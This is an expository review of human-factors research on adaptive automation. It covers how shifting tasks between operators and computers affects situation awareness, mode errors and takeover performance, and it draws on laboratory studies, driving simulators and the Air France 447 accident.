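Catching a stray pointer tests only the first level of situation awareness, so several researchers gave people SAGAT questions in studies where tasks shifted between a person and a computer. David Kaber and Mica Endsley asked whether awareness depends more on how long the computer has the task or on which parts of the task it does.

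### How much the computer does, and for how long

In *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, Kaber and Endsley (1997) split a control task into four functions: monitoring the display, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic, by assigning each function to the person, the computer or both.

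The experiment tested all ten levels of automation on 30 students, who had to eliminate boxes moving towards the centre of a screen before they reached a deadline there. The students earned a reward for each box they eliminated, got no credit for unfinished ones and were penalised for each one that got through. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy. They eliminated the most boxes when the computer helped only to carry out their choices, and fewer when it also helped to generate options.

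The next experiment, reported in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance* (Kaber and Endsley, 2004), shifted part of a control task between people and a computer. The computer took over that part at a low, intermediate or high level for 20, 40 or 60% of the time, and people worked by hand for the rest. They also watched a gauge as a secondary task. Kaber and Endsley compared these combinations with fully manual and fully automated control.

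Kaber's 1996 dissertation, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 30 participants and five named levels. They divide the work like this:

| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Processing | both | person | person | computer |
| Shared Control | both | both | person | both |
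| Blended Decision Making | both | both | both | computer |
| Supervisory Control | both | computer | computer | computer |
| Full Automation | computer | computer | computer | computer |

Presumably, the 2004 paper's low level is Batch Processing, its intermediate levels are Shared Control and Blended Decision Making, and its high level is Supervisory Control.

The level of automation largely determined how well people did the control task and how aware they were. Low-level automation gave the best performance. Intermediate levels gave higher awareness but did not improve performance or make the work feel easier. The share of time under automation had little effect on awareness or control performance compared with the level. It mainly affected how hard people felt the control task was and how well they watched the gauge. They watched the gauge better when the computer did more of the control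 task. This doesn't contradict the research on complacency, because people watched the gauge themselves instead of checking a computer that watched it.

The benefits of the best level of automation and the best share of time did not simply add together either. Batch Processing performed best when averaged over the cycle times, and automation that stayed on all the time performed best when averaged over the levels. But Batch Processing did not reach its own best performance when it stayed on all the time. A designer therefore can't choose the level from one experiment and the timing from another and expect to get both benefits.

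### Why timing alone is not a cure

Almost every trigger in the earlier sections determines when to shift a task. If Kaber and Endsley are right, that timing affects awareness less than which parts of the task the operator still does while the automation is on. A designer could build a perfect detector of high workload, attach it to automation that generates and selects every option, and still leave the operator with a poor understanding of the situation. She would feel less strained and might watch her other gauges better, so the system would look successful unless someone tested her understanding of what the automation was doing.

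Intermediate levels may help because the operator has to weigh the computer's options against her own view of the situation. Under Batch Processing she generates and selects the options herself, which should also keep her involved, but she may work through the queue so fast that she has little time to look further ahead. The data do not test either explanation, but they do fit the 1997 result that help with strategy reduced speed, since the same extra thought could slow people down and improve their awareness.

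A well-timed shift might still improve awareness. Kaber and Endsley varied how much of the time the computer had the task, but they set those shares in advance and did not compare help at the right moment with the same amount of help at the wrong one. The yoked experiment by Prinzel and colleagues did make that comparison, and people tracked better when the shifts followed their own brain signals. However, it did not measure awareness with SAGAT, and results about tracking or workload cannot establish an effect on awareness. With 30 people spread over many combinations of conditions, Kaber and Endsley could also have missed a modest effect of cycle time.

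Higher awareness with no gain in performance raises the question of whether awareness is worth improving. One reply is that operators need it mainly when something breaks. *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, a study from Texas Tech University, supports this. When the automation was unreliable, people took longer to detect an impending collision if it had been helping with the higher stages of the work than if it had only been gathering information. A statistical analysis suggested that poorer awareness of the aircraft's altitudes and destinations accounted for the delay, but it can't prove this because the researchers varied the automation and only observed awareness. The automation did not shift in response to the operator, so the study bears on the value of awareness rather than on adaptive allocation.

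### Which stage of air traffic control to automate

Kaber's group next asked which stage of a controller's work the automation should support: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do or carrying out the decision. Their 2002 radar experiment, described earlier, had compared support for each stage by performance and workload. Perry, Segall and Kaber (2005), in *Measurement of Situation Awareness Effects of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Control*, also measured situation awareness.

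Eight people guided simulated aircraft towards two airports. They had to spot aircraft that would come too close to each other or were heading for the same runway at the same time, and tell one of them to slow down, wait, or change its runway or airport. Each person did two trials by hand and two with each kind of help:

- For acquisition, a line swept around the radar screen, and each aircraft it passed showed its route, speed, airport and runway for two seconds.
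- For analysis, a table listed these details for all aircraft and marked the ones in conflict.
- For decision making, the computer pointed out each conflict and recommended a solution.
- For action, the control tower took over every aircraft within 20 nautical miles of the centre of the screen, which prevented any further conflicts.

As in the 2002 experiment, scores on a gauge task triggered the shifts.

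Awareness was difficult to measure. Two earlier studies of air traffic control, McClernon (2003) and Nunes (2003), had found no differences in SAGAT scores between automated and unaided conditions. Hauss and Eyferth (2003) suggested that this was because controllers concentrate on the aircraft that need attention and stop keeping track of the others, so a question about a randomly chosen aircraft mostly measures whether the controller was attending to it. An expert would therefore lose points for correctly ignoring a harmless aircraft.

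Perry and colleagues therefore changed the test. They froze the simulation three times in each trial, and each time an experimenter picked the three most important aircraft, starting with any that were in conflict. The experimenter marked their positions on a blank drawing of the radar screen so the controller didn't have to remember them. The controller then answered nine questions about each aircraft, three for each level of awareness.

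With this test, perception was better when the automation helped people acquire information than in any other condition, including fully manual control. Total awareness was better with that help than with the automatic tower handover, but it did not differ clearly from the other conditions. While the automation was on, people cleared more aircraft with acquisition, decision and action support than with the table, but they also had more conflicts with decision support than with the table. Perry and colleagues suggested that people had learned to wait for the computer to warn them of a conflict before thinking about how to clear the aircraft.

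Kaber, Perry and colleagues (2006), in *Situation awareness implications of adaptive automation for information processing*, compared this result with a pilot experiment on eight other people, which had found no significant differences in awareness between the kinds of help. McClernon is one of the co-authors, so the pilot may well be his 2003 study, in which case it should not count as separate evidence. Kaber and colleagues took the differences found with the modified test as a sign that it was more sensitive. It may be, but the participants also differed, and chance sometimes produces a null result followed by a positive one in groups of eight.

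The evidence for the positive result may also be weaker than reported. Eight people each did ten trials with three freezes per trial, which gave 240 scores. The reported 227 degrees of freedom imply that the analysis allowed for differences in general ability but otherwise treated almost every score as independent. If some people benefit from the sweeping line much more than others, the scores contain far less information than the analysis assumed, and the reported p-value of 0.005 for perception is too small.

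The gain also has a simpler explanation. Controllers working by hand had to query an aircraft to learn its speed and destination, while the sweeping line displayed these facts every time it passed. If the perception questions asked for the same facts, people with the line did better because they had seen the answers more often. Controllers need those facts, so the benefit is real, but it comes from a better display and would probably be just as large if the line stayed on all the time.

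The result seems to conflict with the 2004 experiment, in which, as Perry and colleagues summarise it, people had better awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or implementation. In air traffic control they had better awareness when it helped them gather information. Perry and colleagues had predicted the reversal, because their simulation was more complex and they expected people to rely on the warnings and stop looking at the radar. Another possible reason is that the boxes were in plain view, so gathering information about them was never the hard part. Awareness probably improves most when the computer helps with whatever keeps a particular operator from seeing or understanding the situation. If so, researchers need to test a rule such as "automate information gathering first" in each new job before applying it there.

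### Letting awareness control the shifts

Kaber's group wanted to use awareness itself as the trigger. The NASA report on these two experiments, *Situation Awareness Implications of Adaptive Automation of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing*, describes the awareness measure as a basis for deciding when to shift control. Such a system would automate a function when the controller's awareness of the traffic became poor, regardless of workload.

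In both of Perry and colleagues' experiments, the gauge task triggered the shifts, and the awareness scores served only to judge the outcome. The awareness test was too slow to use as a trigger in real operations. Controllers answered 27 questions per freeze, nine on each of three aircraft, which took nearly seven minutes per freeze and about 20 minutes of each trial. Real traffic cannot be stopped for that long. Perry and colleagues concluded that someone would first have to develop a way to assess awareness in real time. Since then, Smith and colleagues have built the models described earlier, which are meant to predict SAGAT scores from physiological signals, and Parasuraman's group has used a small test that fits inside the task.

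### Supervising several vehicles at once

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and de Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, simulated a reconnaissance mission with one uncrewed aircraft and one uncrewed ground vehicle. Participants had six seconds to identify each target the aircraft found. They also decided what the ground vehicle should do when it stopped, answered radio messages addressed to their call sign, and watched a map of the area.

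Parasuraman and colleagues used the rate at which participants detected changes on a map as a running measure of the perceptual part of awareness. Eight times in each five-minute mission, an icon on the map jumped two squares, and the participant had to press the space bar if she noticed. People are bad at noticing such changes when something else on the screen flashes at the same moment, a weakness known as change blindness. In a preliminary experiment with 16 people and no automation, participants noticed 13% of the changes that coincided with a flashing status bar and 35% of the others.

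The main experiment, with 16 other young adults, compared three conditions. In manual missions, participants did everything themselves. In static missions, a target recognition program took over identifying the aircraft's targets for everyone halfway through, at about 2.5 minutes. In adaptive missions, the software counted how many of the first four changes the participant had noticed. If they had noticed fewer than half, the program came on at the same point and stayed on. Otherwise they continued manually. A spoken and written message announced the program in advance.

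While the missions ran without pausing, participants also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether there were enemy troops in a certain sector. At the end of each mission, they rated their workload from 0 to 100.

| | Manual | Static | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map changes noticed, second half | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions answered correctly, second half | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
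| Workload rating | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Adaptive and static automation were both much better than no automation on map-change detection, workload and the questions. Adaptive automation beat static automation on map-change detection and workload, but the difference on the questions was not significant. Parasuraman and colleagues report the advantage in map-change detection as 54% in one place and 34% in another, while the detection rates give about 35%. Only four changes occurred in the second half of each mission, so the advantage amounts to noticing about 2.3 changes instead of 1.7.

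This can't show that help works better when it follows the operator's own performance, because the adaptive and static conditions were nearly identical. When the radio task was hard, every participant missed the threshold, so everyone got the program at the same moment as in the static missions. When it was easy, three people did well enough to go without the program in the first round and one in the second. In 60 of the 64 adaptive missions (four per person), the treatment was therefore the same as in a static mission.

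The four remaining missions are too few to explain the gap. Even if the participants in those four had noticed every change without the program and would have noticed none with it, the average would rise by only 6 percentage points, and the observed gap was 15. The rest must come from chance or from some other difference between the conditions, such as what participants believed about the aid. Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that adaptive help would have a larger advantage under high load. It did not, and the help given under high load was not adaptive.

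The difference between the manual missions and the others is much better evidence. Automating target identification freed operators' attention for the map, as the drop in workload also suggests. But the study tested only the benefit of relieving operators of a task, because each mission had at most one shift, from operator to machine, and the program never handed the task back.

The questions are a weaker measure of awareness than they appear. Guessing on every yes-or-no question would yield a score of about 50%, yet participants in manual missions scored 29.7%. They are unlikely to have been that misinformed, so unanswered questions were probably counted as wrong. If so, the score depends partly on whether participants had time to answer, and help that freed their hands would raise it without improving their knowledge.

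The trigger was based on only four events. A participant who would notice 60% of changes in the long run would notice none or only one of four about 18% of the time, and so get help that she didn't need. In an operation lasting hours, the software could count more events, but the count would then respond more slowly to a sudden lapse. Real maps also don't supply a known stream of changes. A designer would have to either add false changes, which is questionable on a map that a soldier relies on, or wait for real ones and check whether the soldier reacts.

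### What later work adds

De Visser and Parasuraman followed this up in 2011 with automation that made mistakes. According to Johnson's (2025) summary in *Teaming With Technology*, adaptive help lowered workload compared with both manual control and static automation, and people trusted it more by the end. This repeats the earlier result for workload but not the one for awareness, which is the result in doubt.

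In Johnson's meta-analysis of 35 studies from 2000 to 2025, adaptive automation improved a group of safety outcomes by about 0.30 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*, confidence interval 0.05 to 0.55). If scores follow a bell curve, this puts the average person with adaptive automation ahead of about 62% of people without it.

Johnson's estimate is the closest thing to a pooled answer, but it answers the question only loosely. Awareness is one of several safety outcomes, alongside detecting critical events and recovering from failures, and Johnson gives no separate figure for it. The comparison condition was manual control in some studies and static automation in others. This difference matters because, in Parasuraman's experiment, the awareness measures rose steeply from manual control to static automation and much less, if at all, from static to adaptive automation. Johnson also counted systems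 in which the operator starts the shifts, so the estimate covers adaptable as well as adaptive automation.

The intervals for performance, safety and workload all extend exactly 0.25 to either side of the estimate. That would be an odd coincidence for outcomes that different sets of studies measured, so the figures are probably rough. Johnson also cites Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment as evidence that adaptive automation supports awareness, but Kaber and Endsley attributed that effect to the level of automation and found that timing affected other outcomes.

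In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) tested awareness during shifts more directly, with 24 US Army aviators working on a version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. A model estimated the aviators' workload from the demands of each combination of tasks, and the system automated a task or returned one to the aviator when the estimate left a target range. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT, a rating scale and eye movements. How the system made the shift and how much it displayed about why it made the shift affected how well the aviators understood the situation.

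All four of their conditions used adaptive automation, however, so the experiment doesn't show whether pilots would have been more aware with fixed automation or none. It does suggest that two adaptive systems with the same trigger can have quite different effects on awareness. A meta-analysis must pool all adaptive systems into one average, which hides that difference.

### Asking questions while the mode keeps changing

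SAGAT suits a system that works the same way throughout a trial, because each random freeze then samples the operator's ordinary state and more freezes give a better average. Adaptive automation changes how the system works during the trial, so the average combines manual work, automated work and the moments just after a switch between them.

Perry and colleagues' design had eight people, two trials for each kind of help and three freezes per trial, which gives 48 freezes for each kind of help. Suppose control shifts every three minutes and the controller is confused for 15 seconds after each shift. She is then confused about 8% of the time, so only about four of the 48 freezes would catch her confused. If confusion cut her score from 70% to 30%, the average would fall by a little over three percentage points. An experiment of this size could not detect that drop, even though an accident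 may happen during those 15 seconds.

Sorting the freezes by mode doesn't solve the problem when the operator's own state triggers the shifts. Perry and colleagues compared manual and automated periods within their adaptive trials. Comprehension was slightly higher in the manual periods, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.062). They took this as support for the idea that automation takes controllers out of the loop. But the automation came on when a controller was monitoring the gauge poorly and went off when she was monitoring it well. The automated periods therefore tended to begin when she was overloaded, and overload could have lowered her comprehension with or without automation. Yoked control would have separated the effect of automation from the effect of overload.

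Freezing the simulation to question the controller can also change the awareness it is meant to measure. A controller who spends seven minutes answering questions about the most important aircraft gets a break from steering them and learns which ones the experimenter considers important, so she may watch those more closely when the simulation resumes. In a trial with fixed automation, this affects all conditions alike. With a performance trigger, it may also change when the next shift takes place, because a rested controller will score better on the gauge.

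The choice of questions matters as much as when they are asked. Perry and colleagues asked about individual aircraft. An operator could answer all of those questions correctly and still take the wrong action next, because she believed she was in control of a task that the computer had taken over a minute before. Endsley's definition covers this, since the state of the automation is a relevant element of the situation, but researchers have to ask who is doing the task now, why control changed, and what would change it back.

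Each alternative to SAGAT lacks something SAGAT provides. Spoken questions during the task avoid the freeze, but the answers depend on whether people have time to respond as well as on what they know, as in the vehicle experiment. Detecting changes on a map gives a nearly continuous record but measures only perception. Parasuraman and colleagues also reported only how many real changes people noticed, not how often they pressed the key when nothing had moved. Bailey and colleagues tested recall of gauge readings in their brain-triggered system. Eye movements show where the operator looked but not how she interpreted what she saw.

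Kaber and Endsley's 1997 design avoided one of these problems by measuring awareness and recovery in separate trials. In some trials they froze the simulation to ask students questions. In others they imitated an automation failure by returning control to the student for a minute at three unpredictable moments. The freezes therefore could not interfere with the recovery. However, they did not know how aware a student was when the automation failed, so they could not tell whether the students who understood the situation were the ones who coped.

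A better test would time the freezes relative to the shifts. The experimenter could stop the simulation 5 seconds, 30 seconds or 3 minutes after a shift, in an order the operator can't predict, and stop a yoked partner at the same moments. Comparing the three delays would show how long any confusion lasts and whether awareness then rises above its level before the shift. With shifts in both directions there are six kinds of freeze, so at three freezes per trial each person would need two trials to experience each kind once, and many more for a stable score. A simulator laboratory could readily do this despite the amount of testing, but none of the experiments described here did.

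## Mode confusion and the cost of each shift

An operator keeps a rough mental record of which tasks she has and which the computer has. When she presses a button to hand over the steering, she updates the record as she acts. When the computer makes the shift, her record is wrong until she notices a signal and works out what it means, which she may have to do during the overload that triggered the shift. Until then, she may press keys for a task that the computer now has, or leave alone a task that has just come back to her.

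### Keeping track of who has which task

*Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of the book *Behind Human Error*, describes a mode error as a joint breakdown of person and machine, in which the user has lost track of the current mode and the machine responds to the same input differently in different modes. Adaptive automation creates many modes. A system that can automate any of three tasks independently has eight possible arrangements, and a key that works in one may do nothing in another.

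*Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, a NASA paper, traces mode problems to operators misidentifying the current mode, not understanding how the system behaves in it, or being unable to predict what it will do next. A shift that the system starts can cause all three. The operator may not notice that the computer has taken over the fuel task, may not know whether it is also watching for pump failures, and may not know when it will give the task back.

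Sarter and Woods, in *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?*, drew on their studies of airline pilots in highly computerised cockpits. They argued that adding modes makes a system more flexible but requires its supervisor to know more and to keep track of which mode the automation is in and what it is doing. An airliner's autopilot can change by itself from climbing to holding altitude, so a pilot cannot work out the mode by remembering which buttons she has pressed. They thought that the growing autonomy of such systems had created new kinds of mode problem, and that new errors follow when designers add modes without helping people to keep track of them.

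In *Concerns about Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (1994), David Woods and the aviation safety researcher Charles Billings cautioned that users might not be able to predict what a truly adaptive system would do. An autopilot that levels off at a selected height follows a rule the pilot can learn and uses a number she chose. An adaptive system may instead act on an estimate of her workload that she cannot see. If Billings and Woods were right, adaptive automation would cause some of the loss of awareness it was proposed to fix.

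### Pressing keys for a task the computer has taken

In *Effects of Selected Task Performance Criteria at Initiating Adaptive Task Reallocations*, a report for NASA, Montgomery (2001) counted mode errors directly. In the first of two experiments, 17 students had to keep the water in two reservoirs between an upper and a lower limit, click on a bar whenever it turned red, and watch four gauges, pressing a key to reset any that rose too high. The computer could take over only the gauges. A label above them read "Manual Mode" or "Automation Mode", and whenever the computer switched modes, a tone sounded and the label changed.

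Every student worked under five arrangements, in periods of less than ten minutes. In one, the student made every shift herself with a key. In two others, the computer took over the gauges when performance fell below a criterion, and the student took them back when she chose. In the remaining two, the computer also gave the gauges back once performance had recovered. In each pair, one trigger used only reservoir levels and the other also used slow clicks and missed gauges.

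Montgomery counted how often students pressed the gauge keys while the gauges were automated. Some arrangements left the gauges automated for much longer than others, so Montgomery divided the count by the number of screen updates during automation. The screen updated roughly every two or three seconds.

| Who made the shifts | Updates with gauges automated, per period | Accidental presses per update | Share of high gauges reset |
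|---|---|---|---|
| Student, in both directions | 18.7 | .014 | .86 |
| Computer took the gauges, student took them back | 52.9 | .061 | .93 |
| Computer, in both directions | 30.1 | .094 | .87 |

The rate was significantly lower when students made every shift than under any other arrangement, and the difference between .061 and .094 was also significant. On average, 0.42 gauges were above the limit at each update. If students pressed keys only for those gauges, they tried to reset more than one in five of the gauges the computer was already handling when the computer made the shifts in both directions, and about one in 30 when they made the shifts themselves. These errors occurred even though the mode label was right above the gauges, where students had to look.

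One possible reason the rate rises when the computer also gives the task back is that errors bunch together just after each takeover. Multiplying the averages gives about 3.2 accidental presses per period when the computer only took the gauges and about 2.8 when it made both shifts. The totals are similar, but in the second case the presses fell within a much shorter time in automation. This would be expected if each takeover causes a few errors and a computer that returns the task has to take it over more often.

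Montgomery doubted that frequent switching was the cause. The trigger that used only the reservoir levels should have switched more often than the combined one, yet the error rates under the two triggers did not differ significantly. Montgomery thought the students were confused because the computer informed them of a shift without involving them in it. The report gives neither the number of shifts nor the time between a shift and an error, so it can't establish the cause.

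Some of these presses may not reflect confusion. A student who sees a high gauge and starts to press the key may hit it just after the computer takes over. The scoring may also have encouraged guessing. Students lost 20 points for missing a high gauge and apparently nothing for an unnecessary press, so a student who was unsure whether she or the computer had the gauges had good reason to press. People would probably be more careful with a control that did harm in the wrong mode.

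Montgomery also counted only one kind of mode error. If a student ignored a high gauge because she hadn't noticed that she was responsible for the gauges again, the data would show only a missed gauge. Students reset a smaller share of high gauges when the computer both took over the gauges and handed them back than when it only took them over. Montgomery attributed this to students spending less time in automation, but some of the misses could be mode errors.

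Students who made every shift themselves had the fewest accidental presses but reset fewer gauges than those with the combined trigger. They also clicked on the red bar more slowly than when that trigger shifted the gauges to the computer and students shifted them back. They earned the most points, but students got points only for gauges they reset by hand. When Montgomery added points for the gauges the computer reset, the advantage disappeared.

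### Asking the operator to make the change

In the second experiment, with 18 students, Montgomery tried to involve the operator in the shifts. The computer sounded a tone when a shift was due in either direction, and the student made the shift by pressing the mode key. If she ignored the tone and her performance did not improve, the mode label changed colour with each further signal, from white to blue, green, yellow and red. Montgomery compared these prompted shifts with the arrangement in which the computer took over the gauges and the student took them back, and with one in which the student made every shift unprompted.

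Montgomery's results support a weaker claim than the report's summary, which states that involving the operator reduced mode errors. Accidental presses were about as frequent with prompted shifts as when the computer took the gauges by itself, whereas in the first experiment they had been more frequent when shifts went in both directions. This fits the idea that prompting helps, but the second experiment left out the arrangement in which the computer makes both shifts, which had caused the most errors. The conclusion therefore depends on comparing two groups of students who worked at different levels of difficulty. With only 18 people, the lack of a significant difference could also hide a real one.

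Students who made every shift unprompted again had the lowest rate, .011, though the gap was significant only when the reservoirs were very hard to control. Students did worse with prompted shifts than when the computer took over the gauges for them. They reset 90% of the high gauges rather than 95%, and they clicked on the red bar about an eighth of a second more slowly.

Montgomery also changed the criterion for a shift. Under the threshold criterion, a shift was due as soon as performance crossed a limit. Under the change-in-performance criterion, it was due only if performance stayed beyond the limit for two screen updates in a row, which filters out momentary lapses. With the stricter criterion, the gauges were automated for 45 updates per period instead of 57. Students scored more points (1,577 against 1,377) and reset only slightly fewer gauges (91.5% against 93.1%).

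The stricter rule reduced accidental presses only when the reservoirs were moderately difficult, and made no clear difference at high difficulty. Montgomery suggested that students made fewer errors because they spent less time in automation. That can't be the whole explanation, because the rate already allows for time in automation, and in the first experiment a shorter time went with a higher rate. The rule may instead have prevented some needless shifts, but without a count of shifts this is a guess.

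### Ten minutes by hand after ten minutes of automation

Parasuraman's group tested whether people do a task worse after automation hands it back to them. Their report on unreliable automation summarizes the experiment, and a companion report gives the details. Twenty-four young adults, none of them pilots, did all three tasks of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery by hand for ten minutes. The computer did one of the tasks for the next ten minutes, and then they did all three by hand again. They went through this half-hour cycle four times over two days.

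Six people had the tracking automated, six the monitoring and six the fuel management. The remaining six spent the middle ten minutes on an unrelated reaction-time task, so that the researchers could separate the effect of automation from the effect of any interruption. People with an automated job still had to supervise it by counting small irregularities, such as a slow drift of the tracking target, and the researchers asked for the count after some blocks. Participants reported about half the irregularities in tracking, 40% of those in monitoring and a quarter of those in fuel management.

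While the computer did one task, people did the others better. Their tracking error fell by 16%, and they responded to gauge faults 19% faster. These gains were reliable only in the first half hour. As people practised, they improved at working by hand but hardly at all at working with the automation. Parasuraman and colleagues had trained everyone only on manual work, and suggested that people may need specific training in supervising an automated task alongside their other tasks.

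The return to manual control produced no significant change on any measure:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | 135.4 | 127.9 |
| Time to respond to a fault | 3.79 s | 3.47 s |
| Faults caught | 86.2% | 83.1% |
| Fuel error | 464 | 443 |

Three of the four scores were slightly better afterwards. This could be due to practice, since the second manual block always came after the first, and practice could also hide a small negative effect of the shift. Comparison with the group without automation should reveal such an effect, and the short account reports no significant difference from that group. But each group had only six people, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

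### Why both results can be right

Parasuraman and colleagues shifted tasks every ten minutes, at the boundary between blocks, so nobody had to wonder whether a shift had happened or why. Montgomery's computer shifted tasks when the students were already doing badly. The students could not predict these shifts, and several could occur in one short period.

The two experiments also measured different things. Montgomery counted errors that students made because they were mistaken about who was in control. Parasuraman and colleagues measured how well people did a task they knew was theirs. A person can be wrong about the mode for a few seconds and still perform normally over the next ten minutes.

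Parasuraman and colleagues scored tracking every second but reported the average for each ten-minute block, which could not have shown a short lapse. If an operator's error doubled for 15 seconds after the tracking task came back, the average error for the block would rise by 2.5%, which is less than the improvement they found. A lapse in monitoring would be even harder to detect. Each block had only four faults, at least 90 seconds apart, so a fault would seldom occur just after a shift. Their result is therefore good evidence against a large, lasting decline in performance after a task is returned, but almost no evidence about the first few seconds.

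Scallen, Hancock and Duley found that cycle length did not affect tracking just after automation, which is some evidence against the idea that each return to manual control harms performance more when shifts come faster. Each return may still harm performance, because an effect that was the same for every cycle length would not appear in their comparison.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (*Transition to Manual*, 2014) used a driving simulator to test whether the predictability of a handover affects drivers. The automated car gave control back either at regular intervals or when the driver had been looking away from the road for too long. Drivers who got control back at regular intervals kept their eyes more steadily on the road and, after about ten seconds, steered more steadily. Drivers in both conditions needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise the car's position in its lane.

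A trigger that responds to inattention therefore tends to return control when the driver is least ready for it. The comparison can't separate the effect of inattention from that of surprise, since the drivers who got control back unexpectedly had also been looking elsewhere. Designers face both problems together anyway, because any trigger based on disengagement returns control to people who are disengaged.

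### How long each spell should last

If settling back into a task takes a fixed time, it takes up a larger share of a shorter manual spell. An operator who needs 40 seconds would spend 7% of a ten-minute spell settling in, but two-thirds of a one-minute spell. She would never settle in the EEG loop that shifted the tracking task about every 14 seconds. The 40-second figure is for steering a car, and people may settle much faster into keeping a target in the centre of a screen, so a designer would have to measure the settling time for each task.

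Long spells of automation cause a different problem, which is that the operator loses context. To resume tracking, she mostly needs to see where the target is and which way it is moving. To resume the fuel task, she also needs to know which pump failed earlier, which tank she was filling and why, and what she meant to do next. The display shows the state of the pumps but not the plan, which existed only in her head or, if the computer has been running the pumps, in its program. She may know that the fuel task is hers again and still need a minute to make a sensible decision about it.

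Parasuraman and colleagues expected people to lose more skill, and more of their mental picture of the task, when automation lasted longer. But they tested only short cycles and left open whether longer ones would cause these losses. Finding no measurable loss after ten minutes does not show that an hour would be safe. The best length for an automated period probably also differs between tasks, with long periods doing the most harm on tasks that need planning.

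### Drivers who have to take the wheel

The same problems arise in cars that drive themselves only some of the time. When the car reaches a situation it can't handle, it issues a takeover request, a signal for the driver to resume control. Drivers respond quickly, taking an average of 2.72 seconds in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis of 129 studies.

Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025), in *Your Interface, Your Control*, ran two simulator studies on how a car might adapt its takeover requests to the driver and the surroundings. In one, 37 drivers did other tasks, such as searching for a shape on a screen, until a sound and a visible countdown gave them 4, 8 or 12 seconds' notice. They took over by pressing a button on the steering wheel and then drove for 40 to 60 seconds. There was no obstacle ahead, and if a driver did nothing, the automation switched off when the time ran out.

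| Notice given | Time left when the driver took over | Time the driver used |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 1.3 s | 2.7 s |
| 8 s | 4.6 s | 3.4 s |
| 12 s | 8.3 s | 3.7 s |

Drivers given three times as much notice used only about one second more of it. They reported more time pressure with the shortest notice than with the longest, but the amount of notice did not significantly affect where they looked, how steadily they kept their speed or how they steered. Gomaa and colleagues nevertheless recommend 12 seconds in busy surroundings and 8 seconds in simple ones. Their evidence for those figures is weak, because the extra seconds help little if drivers press the button as soon as they can and look around afterwards.

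The drivers may not have looked around enough after a takeover. About 4% of their glances then went to the mirrors, compared with more than 7% in an entirely manual drive. This result is tentative, because a separate analysis of the mirrors alone found no significant difference, but it is what one would expect if drivers get their hands on the wheel well before they regain awareness of the traffic.

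In the other study, 29 drivers had seven seconds to take over before the car would reach an obstacle such as a crash or a construction site. The request to take over appeared either on the windscreen, in their line of sight, or on a tablet to the right of the steering wheel. Drivers missed 3 requests on the windscreen and 15 on the tablet, out of what seem to have been 116 on each. When they responded, they took 2.6 seconds with the windscreen and 2.8 with the tablet, and they steered more smoothly after the windscreen requests. The statistical tests apparently treated all 232 requests as independent, although each driver received eight. The differences are therefore less certain than the reported p-values suggest, though the gap in missed requests is still large.

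Gomaa and colleagues suggest that the car should use the tablet when a fast response matters most and the windscreen when smooth driving does. Their figures contradict the first half of this advice, because the windscreen was slower than the tablet only in the more demanding rural scenes, and even there the difference was not reliable.

Gomaa and colleagues also propose adapting the request to where the driver has been looking. They sorted drivers into two groups by gaze. In the results section, the group that spent longer on their other task and less time looking at the road missed 14 requests, 12 of them on the tablet, while the other group missed 4. But the discussion section describes the two groups the other way round, so a designer can't safely take a rule from this finding. The groups also overlapped a good deal. In the study of notice times, an EEG measure of workload showed no differences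 between conditions, which the researchers attributed to the movement involved in driving. Gomaa and colleagues did not build or test a car that adapts its requests in these ways, so it is still unknown whether adapted requests work better than a good fixed one.

### Air France 447

A takeover request gives the driver a few seconds of warning, but the crew of Air France flight 447 had none. According to the French accident investigation bureau's 2012 final report, the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009, with the captain resting and two co-pilots at the controls. Ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected.

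One of the co-pilots said at once that he had the controls, then pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

The crew knew that the autopilot had disconnected. An alarm announces a disconnection, and the co-pilot's words show that he understood it. But they lacked context, and the investigators concluded that they never recognised the stall, although a stall warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The investigators listed several contributing factors, including the lack of a clear display showing that the airspeeds disagreed, and on-screen guidance that may have made the pilots think their actions were appropriate.

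The disconnection came with another mode change, which may have mattered more. Normally the A330's flight computers keep the aircraft from stalling however far back the pilot pulls the stick. When the airspeed readings became unreliable, the computers changed to a mode without that protection. The other co-pilot read out the message about the change, but nobody can know whether either of them understood how it affected the stick. If they did not, pulling back was a mode error in the strict sense, because the same movement would have been much safer a minute earlier.

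An event triggered this return to manual control, so it was not workload-adaptive automation. No system on the A330 measured the pilots' workload. The autopilot disconnected because it no longer had the data it needed, at a moment when a workload trigger would have kept it on. The accident is evidence that a crew can learn from an alarm that they have control without getting what they need to use it, but it is not evidence against workload triggers.

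### Ways of announcing a shift

Montgomery's students got a tone and a label at each shift, and still pressed keys for gauges that the computer was handling. A tone signals that something has changed, but the operator must look at the label to learn whether the task has passed to her or to the computer. If she misses one tone and assumes that shifts alternate, she will guess wrong at every later tone until she checks.

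Advance notice gives the operator time to prepare. Chu and Rouse's flashing symbol and the message in the uncrewed-vehicle experiment both gave some notice. Neither experiment compared its announcement with a different one or with none, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured there. A sudden event, such as the loss of the airspeed readings, leaves no time for notice.

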